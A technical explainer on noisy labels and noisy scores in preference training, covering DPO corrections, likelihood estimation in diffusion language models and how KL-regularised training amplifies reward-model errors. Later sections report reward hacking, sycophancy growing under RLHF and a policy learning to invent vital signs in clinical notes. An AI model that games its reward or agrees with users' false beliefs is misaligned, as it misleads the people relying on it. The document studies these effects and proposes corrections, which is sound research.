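An earlier method, conservative DPO, uses the loss (1 − f) × L + f × R, where f is the fraction of labels that are flipped, L is the loss on the recorded label and R is the loss on the reversed label. Adding f × R rather than subtracting it makes the model less confident. This limits overfitting, but it also shrinks the fitted reward gap between the two responses, which the flipped labels have already shrunk. With 20% of labels flipped and a true gap of 2, the flips alone reduce the fitted gap to 0.99, and conservative DPO reduces it further to 0.56.

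Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the flips into the model's prediction instead. Their loss is, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability that the recorded choice would appear after flipping:

−log[(1 − f) × σ(gap) + f × σ(−gap)].

This loss is never negative. Its average does not equal the clean loss, but the correct gap still minimises that average. The loss has little effect on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the recorded label, whereas ordinary DPO has its largest effect on those pairs. This gives some protection against mislabelled pairs, but it also makes the model slow to learn from a correct label that contradicts a strong initial preference.

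### What happens if the assumed flip rate is wrong

Both corrections estimate the true preference rate as (recorded rate − f)/(1 − 2f), using the assumed value of f. The next table shows the result for a true gap of 2 when 20% of the choices are actually flipped.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 3.10 |
| 30% | infinite |

Correcting with too low an assumed error rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while too high a rate exaggerates the gap. If the assumed error rate is above about 27%, the corrected preference rate would exceed 100%.

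Wang and colleagues proved that their loss still has the right optimum when the assumed flip rate is too high, and they recommend setting it high enough to cover the likely noise. Their proof assumes that one answer in each pair is certainly better, so every judge would choose it if there were no flips. The correct reward gap is then infinite, and overcorrection can do no harm. The assumption fails when people disagree. If 70% of judges prefer the long answer and nobody makes a recording error, correcting for an assumed flip rate of 30% gives an estimate that all judges prefer it.

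We cannot tell from the recorded choices for a single pair which description is right, because a 70 to 30 split fits honest disagreement just as well as it fits a unanimous preference with 30% of the choices flipped. This makes published noise estimates hard to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, are noisy. Im and Li cite work that puts the figure above 25%.

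Error rates also depend on which answers developers choose to compare. Sun and colleagues assumed that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the answers' true scores have a Gaussian distribution. Under these assumptions, judges pick the better answer 67.5% of the time when the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and 84% of the time when it is about 3.2. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that differ more in quality, including answers to different prompts. Since mistakes are more common on close pairs, a single rate of flipped labels for the whole dataset is unrealistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the rate varies between examples.

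### Experiments with noisy preferences

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran the clearest test of the correction. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose classifier scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training, and then reversed each choice with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, the average true reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for the corrected loss, the same as for DPO without flips. When they instead trained a reward model and then used PPO, the average was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 without flips. The experiment suits the correction well, since the flips were random and their rate was known.

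The same researchers tried assumed flip rates from 10% to 40% on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true rate is unknown, and found that 10% worked best. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, conservative DPO by 39.2% and the corrected loss by 51.2%. The best assumed rate was far below the published noise estimates for this dataset. One possible reason is that much of the apparent noise is genuine disagreement, which the correction should not remove.

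Other experiments suggest that moderate random noise does limited damage. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above one half, but harmed performance once the preferences were completely random.

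*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measured how often a trained model ranked test pairs correctly. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, DPO's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2%, while that of Dr. DPO, a variant designed to resist noise, fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Dr. DPO led by 2.6 points with no added noise and by 3.6 points at 40%. The paper attributes the initial lead to errors already in the data, although the variant might also help for unrelated reasons.

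The type of noise appears to matter in some settings but not in others. The 2024 study of noise rates compared three types and found no significant difference between them at equal rates. But *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data with labels flipped according to length, in favour of shorter answers. When 20% or more of the pairs were flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. A model can learn a consistent preference for short answers, so a method built for random errors may not reject it.

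Another approach is to find and correct suspect labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human choices in HH-RLHF and reversed the 25% that didn't match the reward model's predictions. Training with DPO on the altered labels produced a larger improvement than training on the originals, and reversing 20% of the choices in a summarisation dataset also helped. This suggests that the procedure corrected more errors than it introduced. However, the procedure could also erase minority preferences, because a reward model trained on everyone's choices will tend to mispredict unusual ones.

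Noise may do more damage when comparisons are scarce. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that flipping 10% of the labels can severely harm learning in simulated robot-control tasks. The RIME method discards labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that conflict most strongly. In the main tests, a program generated the preferences from a known reward, so every pair had a correct answer and there was no legitimate disagreement between labellers for the method to remove.

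### Does only the order of the answers matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate gaps between scores. If it ranks answers correctly, its scores are an increasing function of the true rewards, and the highest-scoring answer is also the one with the highest true reward. This holds for best-of-n, so uniform impression noise and uniform flips need not change which answer it selects. A theorem by Im and Li supports the view that rankings are robust. They proved that, for data with two well-separated groups of examples, a model trained for a limited number of steps still ranks nearly all new pairs correctly at flip rates approaching one half, given enough training examples.

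Training with a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward gaps between answers as well as their order, because the optimal policy weights each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty coefficient, beta. Developers also tend to use one beta for all prompts. If judges are noisier on medical questions than on coding questions, the learned reward gaps will be smaller for medical answers, and the policy will move less towards the better ones even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Ranking accuracy, which several of these experiments measure, would not reveal the difference.

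Unequal noise can also change the order itself, as in the examples of accuracy and friendliness and of answers A, B and C. Sun and colleagues prove that a learned ranking will match the true one, but their proof requires the learned ranking to agree with more than 85% of the recorded choices. If 25% to 39% of the choices in a dataset are random errors, even a perfect ranking would agree with only 61% to 75% of the choices.

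## Noise in a model's own scores inside the preference loss

An ordinary language model calculates the log-probabilities in the DPO loss exactly, but a diffusion language model has to estimate them. The noise in its estimates passes through the same logistic curve as noise in judges' impressions, but if the variance is fixed, it has the opposite effect and makes the trained score gap too large.

### Why diffusion language models estimate their likelihoods

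An ordinary language model writes an answer from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with only blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Its probability of producing an answer is an average over all the orders in which it could have filled the blanks. An answer of 100 tokens has about 10^158 possible orders, and *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes calculating this probability as intractable.

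Developers therefore replace the log-probability with a lower bound, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. To estimate it, the training program picks a number of tokens at random, hides that many, and has the network predict them:

one estimate = (answer length / number of hidden tokens) × sum of the hidden tokens' log-probabilities.

For example, a network might score the answer "Cyril Ramaphosa", with each word as one token. With both words hidden, it gives "Cyril" a probability of 0.1 and "Ramaphosa" 0.3. With "Cyril" visible, "Ramaphosa" gets 0.9, and with "Ramaphosa" visible, "Cyril" gets 0.5. The answer's probability is therefore 0.09 if "Cyril" is filled in first and 0.15 if "Ramaphosa" is. The average is 0.12, and its logarithm is −2.12. The estimate of this logarithm is −3.51 with both words hidden, −0.21 with only "Ramaphosa" hidden, and −1.39 with only "Cyril" hidden. If one word is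 hidden as often as two, the estimates average −2.15.

That average is the ELBO, the average logarithm of the two orders' probabilities. The true value is the logarithm of the average probability, which is higher by a Jensen gap, here 0.03. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this gap is negligible in a well-trained model. Single estimates vary by much more, with a standard deviation of 1.4 even for this two-word answer.

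### Why the average loss is too high

Zhu and colleagues adapted DPO to LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, by replacing every log-probability with an ELBO. The score gap becomes

s = beta × [(policy ELBO − reference ELBO, chosen answer) − (policy ELBO − reference ELBO, rejected answer)].

Training uses an estimate ŝ built from four ELBO estimates. Adding and subtracting unbiased estimates introduces no bias, so ŝ equals s on average. The loss, −log σ(ŝ), is convex, so its average is too high. Its curvature is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which gives

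average loss − correct loss ≈ ½ × variance of ŝ × σ(s)(1 − σ(s)).

At a gap of 2, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises the average loss from 0.13 to 0.36. The excess is 0.23, and the formula gives 0.21. The curvature never exceeds 1/4, so by a general lemma in *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026), the excess cannot exceed one eighth of the variance. (The lemma that Zhu and colleagues give for this bias omits the minus sign in front of the logarithm, which would make the bias negative.)

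The same inequality appears in preference training for image generators. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a loss called Diffusion-DPO, in which the score gap is a sum over many denoising steps. The training procedure samples one step and multiplies its contribution by the number of steps. The book presents the result as an upper bound on the intended loss. The difference between the bound and the intended loss varies with the policy, so the policy that minimises the bound is generally not the one that minimises the loss.

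### How fixed noise widens the trained gap

Each recorded choice moves the score gap towards the chosen answer with a weight of σ(−ŝ), where ŝ is the model's estimate of the gap. Without noise, the weight is 0.12 on a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 2, and 0.88 on a misranked pair with a gap of −2. With noise of standard deviation 2, the average weights are about 0.22 and 0.78. On average, noise therefore makes the updates too large for pairs the policy already ranks correctly and too small for pairs it misranks.

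Suppose 88% of judges prefer the first of two answers, so that the correct gap is 2. Let P be the average of σ(ŝ), the model's noisy estimate of the probability that a judge will prefer the first answer. The 88% of judgements for the first answer push the gap up with an average force of 1 − P, and the other 12% push it down with an average force of P, so training settles when P is 0.88. At a mean gap of 2, noise lowers P to 0.78, so the gap keeps growing until P reaches 0.88, at a mean gap of about 3.1. The policy then behaves as if 96% of judges preferred the first answer. At a beta of 0.2, the log-ratios of the two answers differ by about 15.7 instead of 10.

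Unlike noise in judges' impressions, noise in the model's own scores lowers the rate the model predicts at a given gap, and training compensates by widening the gap. If the two kinds of noise had the same distribution, their effects would cancel exactly. There is no reason to expect the distributions to match, since one depends on the judges and the other on how many masked copies of each answer the developer has the compute to score.

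### When the noise depends on the policy

The policy's predictions affect the variance of ŝ, so training can also lower the average loss by making the scores less noisy. Differentiating the approximation above gives, among others, the term

½ × σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) × gradient of the variance.

Gradient descent therefore favours policies whose scores vary less from one mask to another. This term arises from the correlation between the errors in ŝ and the errors in its gradient, even if developers don't add it. Because the masks are drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the policy's parameters, ordinary differentiation gives an unbiased gradient of the average noisy loss, which is not the intended objective.

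This pressure can reverse the effect on the gap. When the policy and the reference score the same masked copies, their estimates are identical at the start of training, so the noise in ŝ starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. If the noise's standard deviation is always half the gap and the correct gap is 2, training settles at about 1.8, because widening the gap further would add too much noise. When the noise is small and grows in proportion to the gap, the trained gap is too small if the correct gap is below about 2.4 and too large if it is above that. Convexity guarantees that the average loss is too high, but the direction of the error in the trained gap depends on how the variance changes with the policy.

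### Reducing the variance

Zhu and colleagues proved that the average bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of ŝ, and that the variance the estimates add to each pair's loss is at most four times the variance of ŝ. They also bounded the bias in the gradient using the standard deviations of ŝ and of its gradient. These bounds are loose. If ŝ has a variance of 1, for example, the first bound allows a bias in the loss of 1, whereas the curvature of the loss limits it to 0.125. Even so, reducing the noise in ŝ lowers the limits on both bias and variance. Zhu and colleagues used this result to develop variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), which lowers the variance of ŝ in three ways without biasing it.

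The simplest way to reduce the variance is to score more masked copies of each answer. Doubling the number of copies halves the variance but doubles the compute needed for this training stage. VRPO uses eight copies by default.

It also matters how the copies are masked. The variance of an ELBO estimate is

(variance between masking levels / number of levels drawn) + (variance within levels / total number of copies),

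where the level is the number of hidden tokens. In the two-word example, the variance between levels is 1.83 and the variance within them is 0.17. Eight copies with a new random level for each give a variance of 0.25, but eight copies at one random level give 1.85. VRPO therefore draws a new level for every copy. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise found that most of the variance comes from the random level and little from the choice of tokens. It recommends fixed levels, as in numerical integration.

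Finally, the policy and the reference model both score the same masked copies. A copy with most of its tokens hidden tends to lower both estimates, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the noise. If each estimate has a variance of 2 and their correlation is 0.99, the difference has a variance of 0.04, compared with 4 for independent copies. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, though that name usually refers to samples chosen to have opposite errors. The more usual name for sharing samples to cancel errors in a difference is common random numbers.

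### The LLaDA 1.5 experiments

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA with VRPO on 350,000 preference pairs at a beta of 0.2 to produce LLaDA 1.5. The model's score rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard, which tests answers to difficult user requests. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it rose only from 7.2 to 7.3, and on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro it fell from 37.0 to 35.7. The training took about 405 H100 GPU-hours, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that it added less than 0.5% to the compute used for pretraining.

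These gains include the benefit of preference training itself. Zhu and colleagues varied the sampling to examine the effect of the noise. They measured the variances by repeating the calculation eight times on each of 128 preference pairs.

| Levels × copies per level | Shared copies | Variance of ŝ | Variance of loss | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 0.087 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
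| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 0.032 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 0.0073 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 0.0031 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 0.0026 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2183.7 | 62.0 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Among the runs with shared copies, accuracy on GSM8K improved each time the variance fell. The pattern is less regular on HumanEval, a programming test, where four copies at one level did worse than a single copy despite much lower variance. However, the difference is only four of the test's 164 problems. The variance measurements also look rough. In theory, going from one copy to eight should cut the variance from 44.0 to 5.5, but the measured value was 1.0.

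The run without shared copies is the hardest to explain, because the variance of ŝ was about 1,000 times higher than with shared copies, yet GSM8K fell by less than a point and Arena-Hard reached its highest score. Part of the reason may be that the force on a pair always lies between 0 and 1, however noisy ŝ is. Zhu and colleagues measured the gradient in one layer of the network, and its variance rose only from 2.5 to 10.6. If the reported variance of ŝ is typical, the force was nearly always close to 0 or 1 and averaged about one half, whether or not the model already ranked the pair correctly.

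Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent copies expose the model to more varied data, which may help on some tasks. Alternatively, the extra force on correctly ranked pairs may have moved the policy further from the reference and so happened to raise its Arena-Hard score. The experiments do not test either explanation.

Zhu and colleagues also did not measure the bias, which they describe as difficult to do in practice, but illustrated it with a toy example. Every change in the table affected both the bias and the variance of the gradient, so the better scores could be due to either. A more informative experiment would compare eight copies per pair with one copy per pair on a batch eight times larger. Both setups use the same total number of copies and the same computing power, and both reduce gradient noise by averaging, but only the first shrinks the Jensen gap.

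### One sample at a larger scale

Some later models in the same family used fewer samples. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters on 1.5 million preference pairs, using a beta of 0.1 and estimating each ELBO from a single sample. Halving beta from 0.2 to 0.1 divides the variance of ŝ by four if the ELBO estimates are equally noisy. These models also generate text in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block, so a single sample includes masked tokens from every block of the answer.

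The 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.18 across 47 benchmarks, compared with 73.60 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary language model. One-sample training can therefore produce a capable model. It may still have distorted the gaps. This can't be ruled out because the description of the preference stage includes neither the variance of ŝ nor a comparison with more samples.

For the earlier fine-tuning stage, Bie and colleagues did reduce the noise. They avoided extreme masking rates, which give noisy gradients and teach the model little. They also paired each random mask with its inverse, so that every token was hidden exactly once across the two copies. This pairing is closer to the usual meaning of antithetic sampling.

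A lower bound can also cause trouble without sampling noise. Training on a rejected answer pushes its ELBO down, but the answer's probability may not fall, because it can be higher than the bound. Bie and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning method, SPG, that addresses this by raising a lower bound for high-reward answers and reducing an upper bound for low-reward ones. The successor model, *LLaDA2.1* (2026), still uses the ELBO instead of the exact likelihood in its reinforcement learning.

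### Learning from single answers

Developers often have ratings of individual answers, such as a thumbs up or down, but no comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on these ratings. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted it to LLaDA in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. For each answer, they estimate the policy's ELBO minus the reference's, then subtract the batch average of this difference. Let u be beta times the result, with its sign reversed for answers rated badly, so that u is positive when the policy has moved in the right direction. Apart from a weight, the loss is 1 − σ(u).

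Unlike DPO's loss, this loss has no logarithm, and its curvature changes sign at u = 0. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 therefore raises the average loss from 0.12 to 0.22 at u = 2 and lowers it from 0.88 to 0.78 at u = −2. Each answer's gradient is scaled by σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which peaks at u = 0. The same noise lowers the average of this factor from 0.25 to 0.15 at u = 0 and raises it from 0.018 to 0.047 at u = 4. Noise of a fixed size therefore weakens learning from answers on which the policy has barely moved and strengthens learning from those on which it has moved a long way.

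Jindal and colleagues proved that the bias in the loss is at most the product of the largest weight, beta/4, and the average standard deviation of the centred difference. They used VRPO's shared copies and separate masking levels, and suggested also sharing masks across the whole batch, which would let the batch average cancel more of the noise. According to an automatic judge, the trained model beat the original LLaDA 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. The original LLaDA had no preference training, so these results show that KTO works despite the noise but don't measure how much the noise reduces performance.

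### Reward models with random scores

A reward model can also produce noisy scores by design. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) attached a small diffusion network to a frozen language model. The network turns random noise into a score, so scoring the same answer repeatedly gives a distribution of scores. The spread of that distribution is meant to represent disagreement between people.

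To train the model on comparisons, the paper applies the Bradley-Terry loss to noisy scores and averages the results. If the spread in scores represents real disagreement, the appropriate loss would first average the preference probabilities and then take the negative logarithm. The paper notes that its own loss is higher, by Jensen's inequality. With a mean score gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.36, whereas averaging the probabilities first gives 0.25. The extra loss penalises spread, even when the spread correctly reflects disagreement.

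Their results are consistent with this. They trained one model on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and another on numerical ratings without it. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a reward model picks the best of several answers, the ratings model improved from 56.5% with one score per answer to 65.6% with the average of 32. The comparison model improved only from 64.4% to 65.7%, which suggests that its scores varied much less. But the loss may not be the main cause. Comparisons supply no numerical scores, so the comparison model was also trained on artificial targets with the same fixed gap for every pair, which would narrow its score distribution too.

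## Noisy rewards in KL-regularised training

The optimal policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its weight,

weight = reference probability × exp(score / beta),

where the score includes the reward model's frozen error. Because the exponential is convex, errors that average zero still raise the average weight, and they raise it more for answers whose scores are less reliable.

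### A bonus for uncertain scores

Suppose an answer's score is its true reward plus a Gaussian error with mean zero and variance v. The error in score / beta then has variance v / beta², and the rule for the exponential of Gaussian noise gives

average weight = reference probability × exp(true reward / beta) × exp(v / (2 beta²)).

Adding v / (2 beta) to the true reward would produce exactly the same weight.

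When beta is 0.1 and two equally good answers are scored with errors of standard deviation 0.1 and 0.3, the errors multiply the first answer's average weight by 1.65 and the second's by 90. The noisier answer therefore gets about 55 times as much weight on average, as if its reward were 0.4 higher. This ratio falls to 2.7 at a beta of 0.2 and rises to 8.9 million at 0.05.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the general version for any error distribution:

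effective reward = beta × log E[exp(score / beta)].

They treat an answer as succeeding with probability exp(reward / beta), after shifting rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Conditioning the reference policy on success gives the usual optimal policy. If the reward is uncertain, the chance of success is an average over its possible values, and the bonus comes from that average. Expanding the logarithm gives

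effective reward = mean + variance / (2 beta) + third central moment / (6 beta²) + …

The series stops after the variance when errors are Gaussian, but later terms can dominate when errors are skewed. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of similar answers by 0.99 and underrates the rest by 0.01. The error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. At a beta of 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a bonus of 0.05, but the exact bonus is 0.53. With heavy enough tails, the average weight is infinite.

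Hahami and colleagues describe this optimistic effective reward as the right use of an uncertain reward model under their success model, but to limit reward hacking they prefer to subtract the bonus rather than add it. The ordinary training objective does not justify adding the bonus. It is linear in the reward, so averaging it over all the reward models that might be correct is equivalent to using the mean score. The bonus appears when one averages the policies' weights instead.

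### From average weights to an actual policy

The factor of 55 is an average over reward models that training might have produced, and it ignores the division by the total weight. With that division included, if the policy can give only the two answers above and the reference gives them equally often, the noisier answer's average probability is exactly 50%, because the reward model is as likely to underrate it as to overrate it. When the noisier answer is badly overrated, its weight can grow a thousandfold, but its probability cannot exceed 1. Even so, about half of the possible reward models would produce a policy that gives one of the two answers a probability above 90%.

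The bonus appears within a single reward model when there are many answers with separate errors. We can replace the two answers with two groups of a million, all equally good and equally likely under the reference, with error standard deviations of 0.1 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The noisier group's total weight will then be close to 55 times the other's, and the optimal policy will give that group 98% of the probability. Half of that share goes to the about one in 740 of the group's answers that are overrated by more than 0.9, or three standard deviations. The average score rises by almost 0.9, while the true reward stays the same.

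A language model can produce far more than a million answers to a prompt, but their errors are not separate, since a reward model scores similar texts similarly. If every answer in the noisy group had the same error, the group would behave like the single noisy answer. With a mixture, the shared part of the error moves the group up or down by chance, and the part that varies within the group reliably moves it up. For any group with roughly Gaussian scores,

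effective reward of the group = average score + variance of the scores within the group / (2 beta).

Some of that variance reflects real differences in quality, which training should exploit. The harmful part is the variance of the errors.

None of this applies to fresh noise in a basic policy gradient, because the gradient is linear in the reward. Fresh noise would also produce the bonus in a method that exponentiates each noisy score before averaging.

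### Which answers have the largest errors

Reward models that differ only by chance disagree about particular answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) took reward models trained identically on the same data and compared them on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning questions from a public benchmark. The models gave different scores to the same answer. The gaps between their scores for accepted and rejected answers also differed, so the disagreement was not just a constant added to all of one model's scores, which would be harmless. The models shared everything except their final layers, which had 20,480 trainable parameters in total, so fully separate models might disagree more.

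Statistical theory predicts larger errors for unusual answers. With fixed features, a reward model is a logistic regression, and an error in a coefficient shifts the score in proportion to the feature it multiplies. Suppose the reward model's estimate of the value of an extra hundred words has a standard error of 0.05. The score error then has a standard deviation of 0.1 for an answer 200 words longer than typical, and 0.3 for one 600 words longer. But all long answers share this error, so a policy drifts towards long answers under some reward models and towards short ones under others. Hahami and colleagues list growing length among the documented forms of reward hacking. A consistent preference for length in the training comparisons could also cause that growth, even without variance in the estimate.

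Distance from the training data is not a reliable guide on its own. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by DPO at different values of beta. It measured how far their answers lay from the average training example in the reward model's internal representation, and how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them. With each increase in beta, the answers moved closer to the training data, yet the disagreement grew. The paper suggests that the cause is an interaction between the low diversity of the answers and the disagreement in the narrow region they occupy. Alternatively, distance from an average may be too crude a measure, because an answer near the centre of the data can still combine features that few comparisons have tested.

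Large errors can also occur on answers that the reference policy rarely gives, where ordinary checks miss them. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case in which the reference policy gives bad answers with a small probability, say 1%. The judge correctly scores good answers 0, but it scores bad answers 1 when their true reward is −1. Its mean squared error on samples from the reference policy is only 0.04, but at a beta of 0.1, the policy trained on its scores gives bad answers 99.6% of the time.

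### Errors that go together with a trait

An error may average zero over all answers and still favour those with a particular trait, such as agreeing with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the effect. Let g be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let w be exp(score / beta). Under the optimal policy the trait's frequency is E[g × w] / E[w], with both expectations taken over the reference policy. Subtracting its original frequency, E[g], gives

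change in frequency = Cov(g, w) / E[w].

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait have a higher average weight than answers without it. For a large beta, the change is approximately Cov(g, score) / beta. Since the score is the true reward plus an error, Cov(g, score) is the sum of Cov(g, true reward) and Cov(g, error). An error that is positively correlated with the trait therefore raises the trait's frequency just as a real benefit would.

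At a smaller beta, the spread of the scores can matter more than their average. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief 10% of the time. Answers that agree score 0.1 lower on average than answers that correct the user, but their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the correcting answers.

| Beta | Frequency of agreement under the optimal policy |
| --- | --- |
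| 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 69% |

Training with a strong KL penalty slightly reduces agreement, but with a weak penalty, agreement becomes the usual response. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect less agreement at every penalty strength (beta). Shapira and colleagues likewise note that rare, extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change as the penalty weakens.

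Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average scores to judges' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' preferences, the gap equals the average log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer. The gap can be negative even when judges usually prefer the agreeing answer. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt.

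To see how common such gaps are, they took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Since reward scores were used both to group the prompts and to select the answers, this mainly confirms that the type of answer with the higher average score usually also has the highest individual scores. A model also agreed with users more often after PPO training than before it. This is closer to the theorem's setting, but it is a single comparison.

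The same formula gives a correction. Subtracting

beta × log(average w of agreeing answers / average w of correcting answers)

from the score of every agreeing answer, whenever this quantity is positive, keeps agreement at its original frequency. Among all policies that do not increase agreement, the result is the closest to the uncorrected optimum in KL divergence. In the last row of the table the penalty would be 0.3, even though agreeing answers already score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues did not test this exact correction, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. It needs a program that detects agreement, and training could then exploit that program's errors too. Someone must also have identified the trait in advance.

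### Choosing which answers to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a way to find harmful errors without specifying them in advance. A developer has a cheap judge and can afford expert labels for a few answers, which will be used to correct the judge before training. In the example with 1% bad answers, a hundred labelled answers from the reference policy would include only one bad answer on average.

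They bound the loss from training on the corrected judge by

coverage factor × variance of the judge's remaining error / (2 beta),

with the variance taken over the distribution from which the developer draws answers to label. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between the probability that some plausible final policy gives an answer and the probability of drawing it for labelling. If a final policy might give an answer half the time, but the developer draws it only once in 200 labels, the factor is at least 100.

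Envelope sampling minimises the worst case of this factor. For each answer, one asks how probable it could become if the true reward differed from the judge's score by up to a set amount, then draws answers in proportion to those maximum probabilities. If the difference between two answers' errors can be at most S, and a separate limit on the variance of the errors does not bind, the maximum for an answer is

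q / (q + (1 − q) × exp(−S / beta)),

where q is its probability after training on the uncorrected judge. With S = 1 and beta = 0.25, an answer with q = 0.9 could reach 0.998 and one with q = 0.1 could reach 0.86. The developer would therefore draw them 54% and 46% of the time. Answers that might become common get labelled even if they are currently rare.

In one experiment, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between a correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user believed. It chose wrongly 3.1% of the time. Optimising at a beta of 0.25 against a judge that rewarded agreement raised the error rate to 37.7%. Replacing the judge's scores with true ones for 256 answers drawn from the original model left the rate above 33%. Drawing the 256 answers by envelope sampling instead lowered it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared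 with more than 14,000 draws from the original model.

In the other, more realistic experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge scored the notes for completeness, which rewarded invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Dandapanthula and colleagues had another language model read eight labelled notes and rewrite the judge's instructions, then trained the policy with DPO for 128 updates.

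| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight notes from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight notes from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored the quality of the responses instead of physicians, so the experiment shows improvement only as judged by a stronger model, and doctors might not agree. The method also assumes that the judge's error is within a known bound, which developers usually cannot check. Envelope sampling finds errors that the exponential would amplify, but removing them takes a separate correction step.

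### Estimating the soft value from a few samples

So far the errors have been in the scores. Another bias arises even with a perfect verifier, in methods that estimate the total weight, Z. DPO avoids Z by comparing two answers to the same prompt, but methods that learn from single answers need it, in the form of the prompt's *soft value*,

V = beta × log Z = beta × log E[exp(reward / beta)],

where the expectation runs over answers from the reference policy. V is the highest net reward that any policy can reach on the prompt after paying the KL penalty, and it lies between the reference policy's average reward and the best available reward. If developers knew V, they could train the policy by ordinary regression, adjusting its log-probabilities until beta × log(policy probability / reference probability) equalled reward − V for every answer.

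They can estimate V by sampling N answers from the reference policy, averaging exp(reward / beta) and taking beta times the logarithm. The average is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so the estimate of V is too low. From the Jensen gap formula,

bias ≈ −beta × variance of exp(reward / beta) / (2N × Z²),

so it shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and beta is 0.5. A success has weight e² = 7.39 and a failure has weight 1, so Z is 1.64 and V is 0.247. The variance of the weights is 3.67. With N = 8, the formula gives a bias of −0.043, and summing over all possible numbers of successes gives −0.040. The estimate is 0 whenever all eight attempts fail, which happens 43% of the time.

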